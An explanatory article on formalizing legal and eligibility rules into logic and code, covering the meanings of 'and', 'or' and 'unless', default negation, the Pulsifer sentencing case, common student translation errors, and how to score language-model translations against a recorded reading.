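# How language models misread "and", "or" and "unless" when they translate rules into code

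## What "and", "or" and "unless" mean in logic and in code

Formalization is the translation of a sentence into a logical formula or program code. The resulting formula or code is also called a formalization. Formalizing a rule, such as a section of a statute or a condition for receiving a benefit, lets a computer apply it to individual cases. Lawyers and programmers did this work by hand for decades, and researchers now also give it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

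A translation can get a condition wrong, for instance by putting an age limit of 60 where the rule has 65. It can also contain all the right conditions but join, negate or nest them wrongly, or leave out an exception. This second kind of error is a structural misformalization. It is easy to miss because the code runs whether it joins two conditions with "and" or with "or", and both versions give the same answer for many people.

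### Why people turn rules into code

In an early demonstration, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "conclusion if condition and condition" (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). They chose the Act because it was controversial and fairly self-contained, and because when they wrote the program in 1983 there was no case law yet to complicate it. The program asked for facts such as a person's date and place of birth, worked out whether the person was a British citizen, and could list the rules behind its answer. Sergot and colleagues thought writing rules as formulas was worthwhile even without a computer, because it exposes ambiguities the drafter did not intend and lets people test a rule's consequences before it comes into force.

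Governments later took up the idea under the name "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand's Better Rules programme began the practice in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. The French public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law in Catala, a programming language for legislation. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code, and the state's Fair Trading agency built a compliance tool that uses the code.

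Experts wrote the rules in the older systems by hand. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) contrasts those systems with recent projects in which language models translate statutes into Prolog, Catala or the general-purpose language Python. In one such project, *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model given a single prompt turns Article 6 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into if-then rules and then into a program, and legal experts check and refine both. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) mentions an earlier project with OpenAI's GPT-4 in which evaluators rated 60% of the model's structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than manual ones. That rating doesn't measure how often the connectives were right. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a framework for checking compliance with regulations,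 pairs a code generator with a verifier because the translation "must preserve conditions, exceptions, and dependencies". One of its examples is an article whose third paragraph makes an exception to the consent requirement in the first. Code that includes both paragraphs can still misstate the law if it leaves out the link between them.

### The connectives

A connective is a word or symbol that joins conditions. Logicians define each one by listing the cases in which the joined sentence is true. The definitions here follow *forall x* (2025), a free textbook on logic from the Open Logic Project.

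The conjunction "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. Logicians treat "but" and "although" as "and", ignoring the contrast they add. The negation "not A" is true exactly when A is false. The disjunction "A or B" can be inclusive, which is true when at least one part is true, or exclusive, which programmers write XOR and which is true when exactly one part is. When a menu offers "soup or salad" with the main course, the "or" is exclusive, since a diner who wants both has to pay extra. The conditional is "if A then B". The biconditional, "A if and only if B", combines that conditional with its reverse, "if B then A".

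| A | B | A and B | A or B | A XOR B | if A then B | A if and only if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | false | true | true |

"If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the conditional is true whether B is true or false. "A only if B" also means "if A then B", even though the "if" comes just before B. "Jean is in France only if Jean is in Paris" is therefore false when Jean is in Lyon.

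Everyday speech is looser than logic. In the textbook's example, parents warn a child that there will be no dessert without eating the greens, then refuse dessert after the child has eaten them. The parents have not broken the conditional, but the child heard a biconditional, as most people would.

The scope of a connective, a negation or an exception is the part of the sentence or formula that it applies to. Formulas mark scope with brackets, and a misplaced bracket can change the meaning as much as a wrong word. Two equivalences known as De Morgan's laws describe what happens when a "not" moves across a bracket:

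- not (A and B) is equivalent to (not A) or (not B)
- not (A or B) is equivalent to (not A) and (not B)

When "not" moves inside the brackets, "and" and "or" change places. "Neither A nor B" means not (A or B), which is equivalent to (not A) and (not B). A diner who gets neither soup nor salad goes without both. A translator who writes not (A and B) has instead written "not both", which is true of a diner who gets soup but no salad. In a rule that admits applicants who have neither a criminal record nor unpaid taxes, the same mistake admits an applicant with a criminal record but no unpaid taxes. The two formulas give different results whenever exactly one of A and B is true, and the same result otherwise.

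### A rule to work with

Most of the difficulties with connectives fit into one invented rule:

> A resident qualifies if she is over 65 and has a low income, or is disabled, unless she already receives another grant.

Let A stand for "over 65", B for "low income", C for "disabled" and D for "already receives another grant". The correct formula is then:

`qualifies = ((A and B) or C) and not D`

The "or" is inclusive, since the rule isn't meant to refuse a resident for being poor, elderly and disabled at the same time. Four conditions give sixteen possible combinations of true and false, and the resident qualifies in five of them.

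The outer brackets are necessary because programming languages commonly apply "not" first, then "and", then "or", as Oracle's *Operator precedence* page documents for its own software. Without them, `A and B or C and not D` applies the exception only to the disability route, and an elderly resident on a low income could draw two grants. The English sentence could also be read that way, so someone has to decide which reading is meant before judging any code. Here the exception covers both routes to the benefit.

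### Three readings of "unless"

Logic textbooks usually translate "Q unless P" as "if not P then Q", which is equivalent to "P or Q". The Open Logic Project's example is "You will catch a cold unless you wear a jacket". Under this translation, you will catch a cold if you don't wear a jacket, and you may catch a cold even if you do.

Speakers often mean more than this. Someone who says they will run "unless it rains" probably also means that they will stay home if it rains. That makes the sentence a biconditional, meaning that they will run if and only if it does not rain. P. D. Magnus, who wrote the original *forall x*, long taught the weaker formula and defended it with a test case in *Revising details in forall x* (2018). In the test case, someone says that Ingmar will go running unless it rains, then adds that, honestly, Ingmar will run in the rain too. Magnus thought this sounded coherent,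 which it should not if "unless" already implied that Ingmar would stay in when it rains. But most of his students that semester heard the speaker make a claim and then take it back. Magnus came to think that "unless", like "or", has both readings, and that the right one depends on context.

Allen and Engholm (1980), in *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, distinguish a weak "unless", which means "if not P then Q", from a strong one, which adds "if P then not Q". They found the strong meaning in most legal uses. The weak meaning also occurs, as in "Students will not receive A's, unless they write good seminar papers". A good paper does not guarantee an A, because the grade also depends on homework and an exam.

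Even a strong "unless" can be ambiguous about what the exception does. Under a US court rule, the winning party shall have its costs "unless the court otherwise directs". If a judge directs otherwise, the exception might forbid an award of costs or only remove the duty to make one. The Supreme Court approved a partial award, so on Allen and Engholm's analysis the exception only removed the duty.

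The defeasible reading treats the rule as a default, whose conclusion holds in the normal case but is withdrawn when somebody establishes an exception. The idea comes from law, and Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, traces perhaps its first clear statement to an essay by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Under this reading, the resident qualifies if nobody has shown that she has another grant, whereas the biconditional reading requires that she in fact has none.

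### Why the textbook formula does not define the result

The textbook formula correctly translates the weak "unless", but it is a poor basis for code because it is a constraint, which rules out some outcomes without supplying one for every case. Call the first part of the running rule, (A and B) or C, the base. With a weak "unless", the rule means that a resident who meets the base and has no other grant qualifies. That fixes the outcome in five of the sixteen combinations and leaves the other eleven open.

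If "unless" is read as a biconditional, a resident who meets the base but has another grant does not qualify, which settles five more combinations. The remaining six, in which the resident fails the base, stay open until the reader also takes "qualifies if" to mean "qualifies if and only if". An eligibility program needs a definition of who qualifies, and the rule provides one only under both readings.

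Someone who remembers that "unless" means "or" may skip these steps and write:

`qualifies = base or D`

This code pays the benefit to everyone the exception excludes. It is wrong in all eight combinations in which D is true, and in three of those the resident does not meet the base. The mistake arises because Q in "P or Q" stands for the outcome, but the code replaces it with the conditions for the outcome. Switching to exclusive "or" does not fix this, since `base XOR D` still pays a resident who fails the base and has another grant.

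A clause of this kind in the British Nationality Act provides that the Secretary of State shall not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that the person's continued citizenship is not conducive to the public good. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), by Robert Kowalski, who co-wrote the program, discusses this clause. Read as a constraint, it forbids deprivation without that finding. If a programmer enters it as an ordinary rule, "the minister is satisfied if the minister deprives", the program infers from any deprivation that the minister was satisfied, so the clause no longer prevents any deprivation. Kowalski's remedy is to add the finding as a further condition to each rule that permits deprivation, just as "and not D" adds a condition to the rule in the running example.

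### What a program concludes from missing facts

So far each condition has been either true or false, but real files have gaps. Suppose a resident is over 65 and has a low income, but her file has no entry about other grants. In ordinary logic, these facts do not determine whether she qualifies.

Prolog still gives an answer because its "not" is default negation, or negation as failure, which means "not D" holds when every attempt to prove D fails. With no record of another grant, the resident qualifies. If such a record is added later, the program no longer reaches that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never removes a conclusion that already follows.

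Default negation is safe under the closed world assumption, which holds that anything the program cannot establish is false. In the lecture notes *L06 Negation*, Fodor gives the example of a traveller who finds no 9:14 train in a railway timetable and concludes that none runs, because the timetable lists every train. The assumption suits a complete register of grants but works much less well for a form if nobody has asked the applicant about grants yet.

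Sergot and colleagues found that default negation handled most exceptions in the Nationality Act well. They coded one section as a general rule that ends in "and not" plus a separate condition, which covers the grounds on which the Act blocks citizenship. The rule on abandoned infants was harder to code. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country, "unless the contrary is shown". A direct translation turns the part about parents into "not [the child was not born to a qualifying parent]".

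If both negations are ordinary, they cancel out, and somebody has to prove that the child has a qualifying parent. Making both default negations also fails. When the parents are unknown, the program cannot show that a qualifying parent exists, so it concludes that the child was not born to one. This blocks the rule and denies the foundling the citizenship that the Act was meant to grant. The correct version needs a default "not" on the outside and an ordinary "not" on the inside, so that the child is a citizen as long as nobody can show that the parents did not qualify. The Prolog system had no general way to express this, so the group settled for having the program ask its user for the negative facts. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, later extended logic programs to allow both kinds of "not".

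### "Unless" as an operator in L4

L4, a programming language for laws and contracts, has a built-in word for exceptions, `UNLESS`. Legalese's *UNLESS* page defines `A UNLESS B` as `A AND NOT B`. This definition and the textbook formula, "A or B", give opposite values whenever B is true, because A stands for the rule's conditions in L4 and for its outcome in the textbook formula.

UNLESS also binds more loosely than AND and OR, which means that it applies to everything before it. `A OR B UNLESS C` stands for `(A OR B) AND NOT C`. The grouping `A OR (B AND NOT C)` would be wrong, and the page includes a test that separates the two: `TRUE OR FALSE UNLESS TRUE` has to come out false, while the wrong grouping makes it true. Because AND binds tightest of the three, the running rule needs no brackets in L4:

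`over 65 AND low income OR disabled UNLESS receives another grant`

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In an example from Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, a licence holder may drive unless the licence is suspended, unless a court has stayed the suspension. L4 groups a chain like this to the right, as `a AND NOT (b AND NOT c)`, so a driver with a stayed suspension may drive. A programmer could write an equivalent formula using only AND, OR and NOT, but Legalese advises against it and recommends one named rule for each legal provision, so that a lawyer can compare the code with the statute clause by clause.

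A rule written with L4's UNLESS is laid out like a defeasible rule, but Legalese acknowledges that UNLESS is ordinary logic, so it does not retract a conclusion when someone adds a new rule. For missing facts, Legalese's guide to the language describes a third value, "unknown", beside true and false, and an optional mode that counts unknown as false. The choice to use that mode determines whether the resident with the incomplete file gets her benefit now or has to answer another question first.

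## Deciding what a rule means before judging its translation

A translation is right or wrong only relative to one reading of the rule. The formula for the resident's grant is correct if the exception covers both routes to the benefit. If the exception covers only disabled residents, the correct translation is `(A and B) or (C and not D)`. Testing the code cannot show which reading is right.

Without a fixed reading of a rule, an evaluator can't tell a model's mistake from a difference of opinion about what the rule means. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system that uses language models to turn policies into rules, lists ambiguous clauses, nested exceptions and scope errors among the remaining problems. But a translation can only have a scope error if the original sentence, read in context, has one correct scope.

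*Revisiting the Ambiguity of "And" and "Or" in Legal Drafting* (Adams and Kaye, 2006) distinguishes ambiguity, where a provision has two or more alternative meanings, from vagueness, where it is imprecise. "Low income" is vague until somebody sets a threshold, but the threshold doesn't affect how the conditions combine. The scope of "unless" is ambiguous, and each meaning needs its own formula.

To decide what a rule means, the evaluator writes each plausible meaning as a formula and looks for an input on which the formulas give different results. Sometimes no such input exists. For example, Adams and Kaye point out that a power of attorney that "will survive Smith's death and incompetence" most naturally means the same with "or" in place of "and". If one does exist, the evaluator uses the rest of the document, the purpose of the rule and any court ruling to decide what the result should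 be, and writes it down before looking at a model's output.

### Six ambiguous sentences

The invented sentences below each have at least two formulas. In the fourth, `may(X)` means that X is permitted.

| Sentence | One reading | Another reading | Discriminating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers qualify. | `child or teenager` | `child and teenager` | a six-year-old |
| Applicants must not have a job and a scholarship. | `not (job and scholarship)` | `(not job) and (not scholarship)` | an applicant with a job but no scholarship |
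| The penalty is a fine or ten days in jail. | `fine or jail` | `fine XOR jail` | a judge imposes both |
| Tenants may keep a cat or a dog. | `may(cat) and may(dog)` | `may(cat) or may(dog)` | the landlord allows cats but forbids dogs |
| Travellers need a passport and a visa or a residence permit. | `(passport and visa) or permit` | `passport and (visa or permit)` | a traveller with only a residence permit |
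| Entry is free for pensioners or students unless they arrive after noon. | `(pensioner or student) and not late` | `pensioner or (student and not late)` | a pensioner who arrives after noon |

"Children and teenagers qualify" combines the rule that children qualify with the rule that teenagers qualify. A single condition in code has to join the groups with "or", because belonging to either is enough. Copying the "and" would exclude a six-year-old, who is not a teenager. Adams and Kaye find no ambiguity when the categories can't overlap, as in "hospital and burial expenses". "Temporary and part-time employees" is harder, since it could mean everyone in either group or only employees who are both temporary and part-time. If a company must indemnify "every director and officer", it probably must indemnify every director and every officer, though the phrase could mean only people who hold both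 positions.

Some lists have no "and" or "or" between their items. A computational policy analyst gives two examples in *When policies are written by humans*. Both open with "Persons with the following qualifications are eligible to apply". One list continues with five years of experience, three letters of reference and up-to-date certifications, and the other with a Ph.D., a J.D. and an M.A. Readers who know how hiring works will require everything on the first list but only one degree from the second. They will also accept a candidate with two of the degrees, so the missing "or" is inclusive. The analyst thinks language models, unlike older language software, may have enough cultural knowledge to make these inferences.

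An "and" before the last item in a list doesn't always mean that a rule requires every condition. A reader commenting on Language Log's *The billion-dollar conjunction* (2015) claimed that lawyers always interpret it as requiring them all. The linguist who wrote the post disagreed, citing Adams's advice to introduce alternatives with "one or more of the following" and still end the list with "and".

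**"And" after a negation.** A rule against doing "A and B" can forbid each thing separately or only the combination. Adams and Kaye think "Acme shall not notify Able and Baker" more naturally forbids notifying either one, and they warn drafters not to rely on this wording to forbid only the combination. But people understand "don't drink and drive" to forbid only the combination. In *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023) searched more than a billion words of American news text and found 299 instances of "not drink and drive" but only one of "not drink or drive". People usually discourage smoking and drinking separately, and the same search found 107 instances of "not drink or smoke" but only two with "and". Writers therefore tend to choose "or" when they want to forbid each thing separately, which counts against Adams and Kaye's view of how "and" is naturally read.

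**Inclusive and exclusive "or".** Drafting manuals have long taught that "or" is ambiguous, and an influential one by Reed Dickerson held that it is usually inclusive. Adams and Kaye disagree. They follow *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* in holding that "or" is inclusive in its strict meaning but usually implies "not both", because a speaker who knew both parts were true would normally say "and". On their view, a judge may not impose both penalties under "a $500 fine or ten days in jail". A drafter who wants to allow both should add "or both".

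A café rule allowing "milk or sugar" lets customers have both. It is also hard to imagine a provision on "temporary or part-time employees" that leaves out an employee who is both. These examples suggest, as a working rule for evaluators, that an "or" between outcomes often offers a choice of one, while an "or" between qualifying conditions normally includes people who meet both.

**Permission with "or".** People usually hear "Tenants may keep a cat or a dog" as permission for each animal, so the formula needs "and" between the two permissions. The formula `may(cat) or may(dog)` is too weak, since it is true even if the landlord allows only cats. Whether a tenant may keep both animals is a separate question. Adams and Kaye would say no, as they read "Acme may dissolve Subsidiary A or Subsidiary B" as permission to dissolve either one but not both. Changing "or" to "and" in that sentence creates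 a new ambiguity, because it could mean that Acme must dissolve both or neither.

Adams and Kaye describe an Alabama case in which a bank lost its claim because of this kind of wording. SouthTrust Bank's lease for a cash machine at a mall gave it the exclusive right to operate "an ATM or any other type of banking facility". When the landlord signed a lease with another bank, SouthTrust claimed that its exclusive right also covered bank branches. In 2003 the Alabama Supreme Court found the "or" ambiguous and interpreted it against SouthTrust, which had drafted the lease, so the bank had an exclusive right to one or the other, but not to both. Adams and Kaye accept the result but think the sentence was never ambiguous. They think the drafter probably chose the wrong word and should have written "an ATM and, at its discretion, any other type of banking facility".

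**"And" mixed with "or".** The two formulas for the traveller give the same result for everyone who has a passport and differ only for people who have a residence permit but no passport, so a test with only passport holders would miss the error. Code without brackets follows the programming language's order of operations, but English has no such order. Adams and Kaye recommend numbering the alternatives or adding "either", as in "Able and either Baker or Charlie".

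A phrase at the end of a list can create a similar ambiguity. *Template Ambiguity* (2015) discusses a contract condition that mentions a stock sale or an asset sale "in connection with a Reorganization". The condition could mean `(stock sale or asset sale) and reorganization` or `stock sale or (asset sale and reorganization)`. A stock sale without a reorganization satisfies only the second.

**"Unless" after a list.** Lawyers have a rule of thumb for closing phrases, called the doctrine of the last antecedent. According to a standard treatise quoted in Judicature's *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart*, a qualifying phrase applies only to the last item before it, but a comma before the phrase is evidence that it applies to the whole list. The museum's rule has no such comma, so the doctrine would limit the exception to students. That would be odd if the museum wanted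 to keep its afternoons for paying visitors, and the treatise calls the doctrine "not inflexible and uniformly binding". The rule about the resident's grant has a comma before "unless", which supports applying the exception to both routes.

### Pulsifer v. United States

The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), had to interpret an "and" in a negated list. Federal law sets mandatory minimum sentences for some drug crimes but lets judges go below them if the defendant meets five requirements. Under the first of these, the court must find that the defendant "does not have":

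- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, not counting points from 1-point offenses;
- (B) a prior 3-point offense; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offense.

The points come from the federal sentencing guidelines and mostly depend on the length of earlier sentences. A sentence of more than 13 months normally adds three points, and one between 60 days and 13 months adds two.

The government read the list as three separate requirements:

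`eligible = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)`

Mark Pulsifer, who had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least 15 years in prison, argued that only the combination ruled a defendant out:

`eligible = not (A and B and C)`

He had two earlier 3-point offenses, which gave him six points, but no 2-point violent offense. He therefore had A and B but not C. The formulas give the same result for defendants with all or none of the three features, and different results for everyone else. In the table, "eligible" refers only to this first requirement.

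| Criminal record | A | B | C | Government's formula | Pulsifer's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no earlier offenses | no | no | no | eligible | eligible |
| one violent 2-point offense | no | no | yes | not eligible | eligible |
| two 3-point offenses (Pulsifer) | yes | yes | no | not eligible | eligible |
| five violent 3-point offenses | yes | yes | no | not eligible | eligible |
| one 3-point and one violent 2-point offense | yes | yes | yes | not eligible | not eligible |

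The Court ruled for the government by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that grammar permits both readings. "I'm not free on Saturday and Sunday" usually means that the speaker is busy on both days, whereas "don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination. The majority thought that replacing "and" with "or" would not have removed the ambiguity, because the new list could still mean "does not have A, or does not have B, or does not have C". It concluded that the choice between the readings had to depend on what the three items were.

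The majority's main argument was that, under Pulsifer's formula, Congress could have left A out without changing anyone's eligibility. A defendant with a 3-point offense and a 2-point offense has five points, which is more than four, so anyone with B and C also has A. The formula therefore reduces to `not (B and C)`. The majority also thought the formula sorted defendants badly, because someone with five violent 3-point offenses would be eligible, but someone with one 3-point offense and one violent 2-point offense would not.

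Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought an ordinary reader would read the provision as Pulsifer did. He argued that "if the defendant does not have" works much like "unless the defendant has", and that "unless he has A, B, and C" suggests all three together. Three of the law's other requirements use "or" where a single feature is enough to disqualify someone. The dissent also relied on the singular "the defendant", because "a charitable and educational institution" is one institution with both features, while "charitable and educational institutions" might be two groups.

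The dissent also rejected the arithmetic. The guidelines do not count points for some convictions, including a 3-point offense if the defendant finished the sentence more than 15 years ago. Someone with an old 3-point offense and a recent violent 2-point offense would then have B and C but only two countable points. Item A would keep that person eligible, so it would not be redundant. The majority answered that an offense that adds no points is not a "3-point offense". Much of the dispute about "and" was therefore about how to define one of the conditions, and an evaluator who looked only at the connectives would have missed this.

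Finally, the dissenters invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The majority found no real doubt after considering the context. According to figures cited in the dissent, about 66% of drug offenders would be eligible under Pulsifer's reading and about 44% under the government's. The ruling affected people such as Navorias Sapp, whom a Florida district court had found eligible and sentenced to 84 months. After *Pulsifer*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, agreed with the government that the sentence was an error because Sapp faced a 15-year minimum.

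Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Finds for US in First Step Act Sentencing Case* (2024) reported that the Court had said "and" doesn't mean "and". The majority itself said that "and" kept its meaning and that the question was what it joined. Both descriptions lead to the same results, because the government's formula, `(not A) and (not B) and (not C)`, is equivalent to `not (A or B or C)` by De Morgan's laws. An evaluator should accept either formula, even though only the first keeps the statute's "and".

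Before the decision, Tobia and colleagues had tested how ordinary Americans read such a list. They showed participants cards with pictures of animals or cutlery and asked them to select, for example, every card that "does not have a cat, dog, and elephant". After exclusions, the sample was 367 people across the different wordings. With "and", 50% chose the cards missing at least one of the three, 38% chose only the card that had none of them, and 12% chose some other set. With "or", everyone chose the card with none.

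The 50% is probably too low, because choosing "not all three together" meant selecting 13 cards correctly, and only 76% managed this even when the instructions said "all three". The Supreme Court therefore adopted the less common reading among people who saw only neutral items. This shows that the sentence pattern alone can't supply an intended reading, but not that the Court was wrong, since its main reasons came from the items on the list. Tobia and colleagues also found 125 negated lists with this structure in the United States Code, and the surrounding words settled the meaning in only two of them, once for each reading.

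### Recording a reading and scoring against it

Most disputed wording has a majority reading. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, gave 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people the wording from 180 real disputes. In a given case, about three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one interpretation, and the court had chosen that interpretation in four out of five cases. AI models predicted the consensus about as well as judges did. That makes them useful for finding rival readings, but an evaluator who lets a model choose the intended reading may build that model's tendencies into the test.

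A small survey can help an evaluator who isn't sure whether readers agree on what a rule means. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a method called DELTA, in which a varied group of raters considers several realistic cases and judges whether a policy permits each one and whether it prohibits it. The method averages each rater's two answers into one judgment, measures how much the raters disagree on each case, and averages that disagreement over the cases. The score depends on which cases are used, so the survey should include discriminating cases, where different readings of the rule give different answers. If raters see only residents without another grant, they will all agree about the rule in the running example, but the survey won't show whether they interpret its exception the same way.

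The evaluator then records the decision in enough detail for someone else to challenge it. For the running rule, the record might look like this:

- Intended reading: `((A and B) or C) and not D`
- Rejected reading: `(A and B) or (C and not D)`
- Discriminating case: a resident who is over 65, has a low income, is not disabled and already receives another grant. The intended reading refuses her and the rejected one pays her.
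- Reason: the comma before "unless" separates the exception from the whole list, and nothing in the rule suggests that only disabled residents should lose the benefit.
- Decided by: name and date, before any model's answers were available.

The date matters because readings can change. Before *Pulsifer*, four federal appeals courts had adopted the government's formula and three had adopted Pulsifer's, so the correct answer depended on where the defendant was sentenced.

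**One reading with a recorded reason** is the simplest basis for scoring, because a solver can automatically check whether each translation is equivalent to the reference formula. It suits rules whose meaning is clear from context and provisions that a court has already interpreted. If readers are closely divided, however, it penalizes a model for a reading that many people share. The evaluator can reduce this problem by stating the intended reading in the prompt or by rewording the rule, though a test with reworded rules no longer measures how a model handles the original text. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports promising early results from two related remedies, prompts modelled on legal principles of interpretation and a procedure that repeatedly rewrites rules to make them less ambiguous.

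**Accepting several formulas** is fairer when the context leaves two readings open. For the traveller's rule, either grouping would then pass, but `passport and visa and permit` would still fail. The evaluator should record which formula each answer matches, because otherwise a model could get full marks while reading two identical clauses differently. This approach also suits deliberately ambiguous wording. Allen's *Symbolic Logic* distinguishes such ambiguity from the inadvertent kind that leads to much litigation.

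**Giving credit for asking** what a rule means makes most sense when the code will decide real cases and somebody with authority can answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns about models that settle on a single meaning where a judge would compare several and justify the choice. People who run the resulting program see only its result, not the choice of meaning behind it. A useful question names the competing readings and a case where they differ, such as "Does a pensioner who arrives after noon still get in free?" A general remark that the rule may be ambiguous should get no credit. The test also needs to include unambiguous rules and deduct marks for asking about them, or a model could score well by questioning every sentence.

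## The errors people make when they turn sentences into logic and queries

Once an evaluator has settled the intended reading of a rule, they need to know which errors to look for. Students in logic courses have done the same translation task for decades, and automatic graders have recorded their wrong answers. These students rarely confuse plain "and" with "or", but they have much more trouble with "only if", "if and only if", "not both" and "neither ... nor".

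Most studies of these answers report what share of the wrong answers contain a given mistake. An error rate measures how often people get a sentence wrong. A mistake can have a large share even when the error rate is low, if the few people who get the sentence wrong all make the same mistake.

### Two large collections of wrong answers

*An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic* (Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues, 2008) analysed one exercise from the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic*. Students translate twenty English sentences about blocks, such as "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b", and submit their translations to an online grading program, the Grade Grinder. The program uses a theorem prover to accept any formula equivalent to the reference formula.

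Between 2000 and 2007, students submitted the exercise more than 74,000 times, and 57% of the submissions contained at least one error. 11,925 students produced 148,681 wrong translations. Each submission covers twenty sentences, so about one translation in ten was wrong. Students could try again after an error, so these figures include repeated mistakes by the same student.

The researchers defined 45 types of error and wrote a program to recognise them, which could classify about 85% of the answers. These were the ten most common types:

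| Error | Count | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional reversed ("if B then A" for "if A then B") | 25,084 | 25.86% |
| Biconditional in place of a conditional | 17,518 | 18.06% |
| Conditional in place of a biconditional | 11,362 | 11.71% |
| Negation error | 8,954 | 9.23% |
| Incorrect scope | 5,422 | 5.59% |
| Failure to mark scope | 4,701 | 4.85% |
| Wrong argument, such as the wrong block | 4,474 | 4.61% |
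| "And" in place of a conditional | 3,187 | 3.29% |
| Conditional in place of "and" | 2,091 | 2.16% |
| Biconditional in place of "and" | 1,514 | 1.56% |

The counts and percentages imply a base of about 97,000 errors, so the percentages are not shares of all 148,681 wrong translations. The listed errors do not include swapping "and" for "or" or the reverse. But the exercise comes from the chapter that introduces conditionals, and twelve of its twenty sentences need one. Sentences with more lists and fewer conditionals would produce a different ranking.

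The labels also depend on the reference formula. "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d" can be written as `if T then F` or as `(not T) or F`. A student who writes `T or F` may have confused "if" with "or" or forgotten the "not". Barker-Plummer and colleagues count the error as a wrong connective because their reference formula is the conditional.

Some errors involve the wrong letters and have nothing to do with structure, so a study of connectives has to count them separately. For "At least one of a, c, and e is a cube", students wrote 758 times that a, b or c was a cube, apparently because they are used to naming letters in order. Such slips made up 20% of the errors on sentences whose letters skip part of the alphabet, and 4% on the others.

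The other large collection comes from Iltis, a tutoring system at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Its translation task, described in *Introduction to Iltis* (2018), gives students the variables and their meanings, so they only have to decide how to combine them. The system then compares the student's formula with a correct one. In *Discovering and quantifying misconceptions in formal methods using intelligent tutoring systems* (2023), Schmellenkamp, Latys and Zeume used Iltis data to count mistakes that earlier researchers had mostly studied in interviews with fewer than 20 people.

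*Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 6,106 wrong formulas from this collection, which students had written for 58 statements. A language model proposed edits to correct them, such as "swap the two sides of the conditional", and a program checked how many formulas each edit repaired. The edits accounted for 84% of the wrong formulas, compared with 72% for the mistakes that the 2023 study had listed by hand.

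The Bochum results resemble those from the Grade Grinder. Reversed conditionals were again the most common error, at 23% of wrong formulas. Students wrote a biconditional for a conditional in 12% of them and a conditional for a biconditional in 11%. This collection also leans towards conditionals, as about 44% of the wrong formulas were translations of statements with "only if".

The Bochum data are also grouped by the wording of the statement. The table gives the most common identified error for nine of the 34 groups. The percentages are shares of the wrong formulas in each group, and Killich and colleagues do not report how many students got each statement right.

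| Wording | Wrong formulas | Most common error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| only if | 467 | biconditional | 54% |
| if and only if | 712 | conditional in one direction | 88% |
| neither ... nor | 67 | "or" for "and", usually as `not (A and B)` | 37% |
| if neither ... nor | 82 | "or" for "and", usually as `not (A and B)` | 45% |
| none of | 46 | "or" for "and", usually as `not (A and B)` | 78% |
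| not all of | 537 | exclusive "or" | 42% |
| either ... or | 182 | inclusive "or" | 50% |
| and | 64 | "or" | 78% |
| or | 36 | "and" in at least one place | 83% |

### "Only if" and the order of words

In the Grade Grinder exercise, "If a is a tetrahedron then it is in front of d" and "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b" have the same logical form, but the "only if" wording led to more than six times as many errors. The researchers report 1,361 solutions for the "if" sentence and 8,981 for the "only if" sentence. These must be counts of wrong answers, since students submitted both sentences tens of thousands of times. Biconditionals made up 12% of the wrong answers for the "if" sentence and 58% for the "only if" sentence. The Bochum share for simple "only if" statements is similar, at 54%.

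Barker-Plummer and colleagues suggest that "only if" makes students think of "if and only if". Everyday speech may add to the confusion, since people often hear a conditional as a biconditional, as the child did in the dessert example.

The other common mistake with "only if" is reversing the implication, which accounts for 35% of the wrong Bochum formulas in the simple "only if" group. For the statement "Anna goes to the cinema, but Bob only goes if Celine does", students often write that Bob goes if Celine does. The correct formula means that if Bob goes, Celine goes too, so Bob can stay at home even when Celine goes.

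Reversing an "only if" rule or translating it as a biconditional turns a necessary condition into a sufficient one. Suppose a resident may receive a grant only if she has applied for it. Both mistranslations give the grant to everyone who applies. Either error shows up when an applicant fails some other requirement but still gets the grant.

Students also tend to keep the conditions in the order they appear in the sentence. This works for "If A then B" but not for "c is to the right of a, provided it is small", where the condition comes last in the sentence but must come first in the formula. Copying the order gives "if c is to the right of a, then it is small".

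Barker-Plummer and colleagues tested this by comparing the twelve sentences that need a conditional. Reversals made up 66% of the answers counted for the four sentences that require a change of order, and 43% for the eight that do not. These figures are also best understood as shares of wrong answers. Each sentence had between 318 and 8,361 answers, far fewer than the number of submissions, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of students reversed the conditional.

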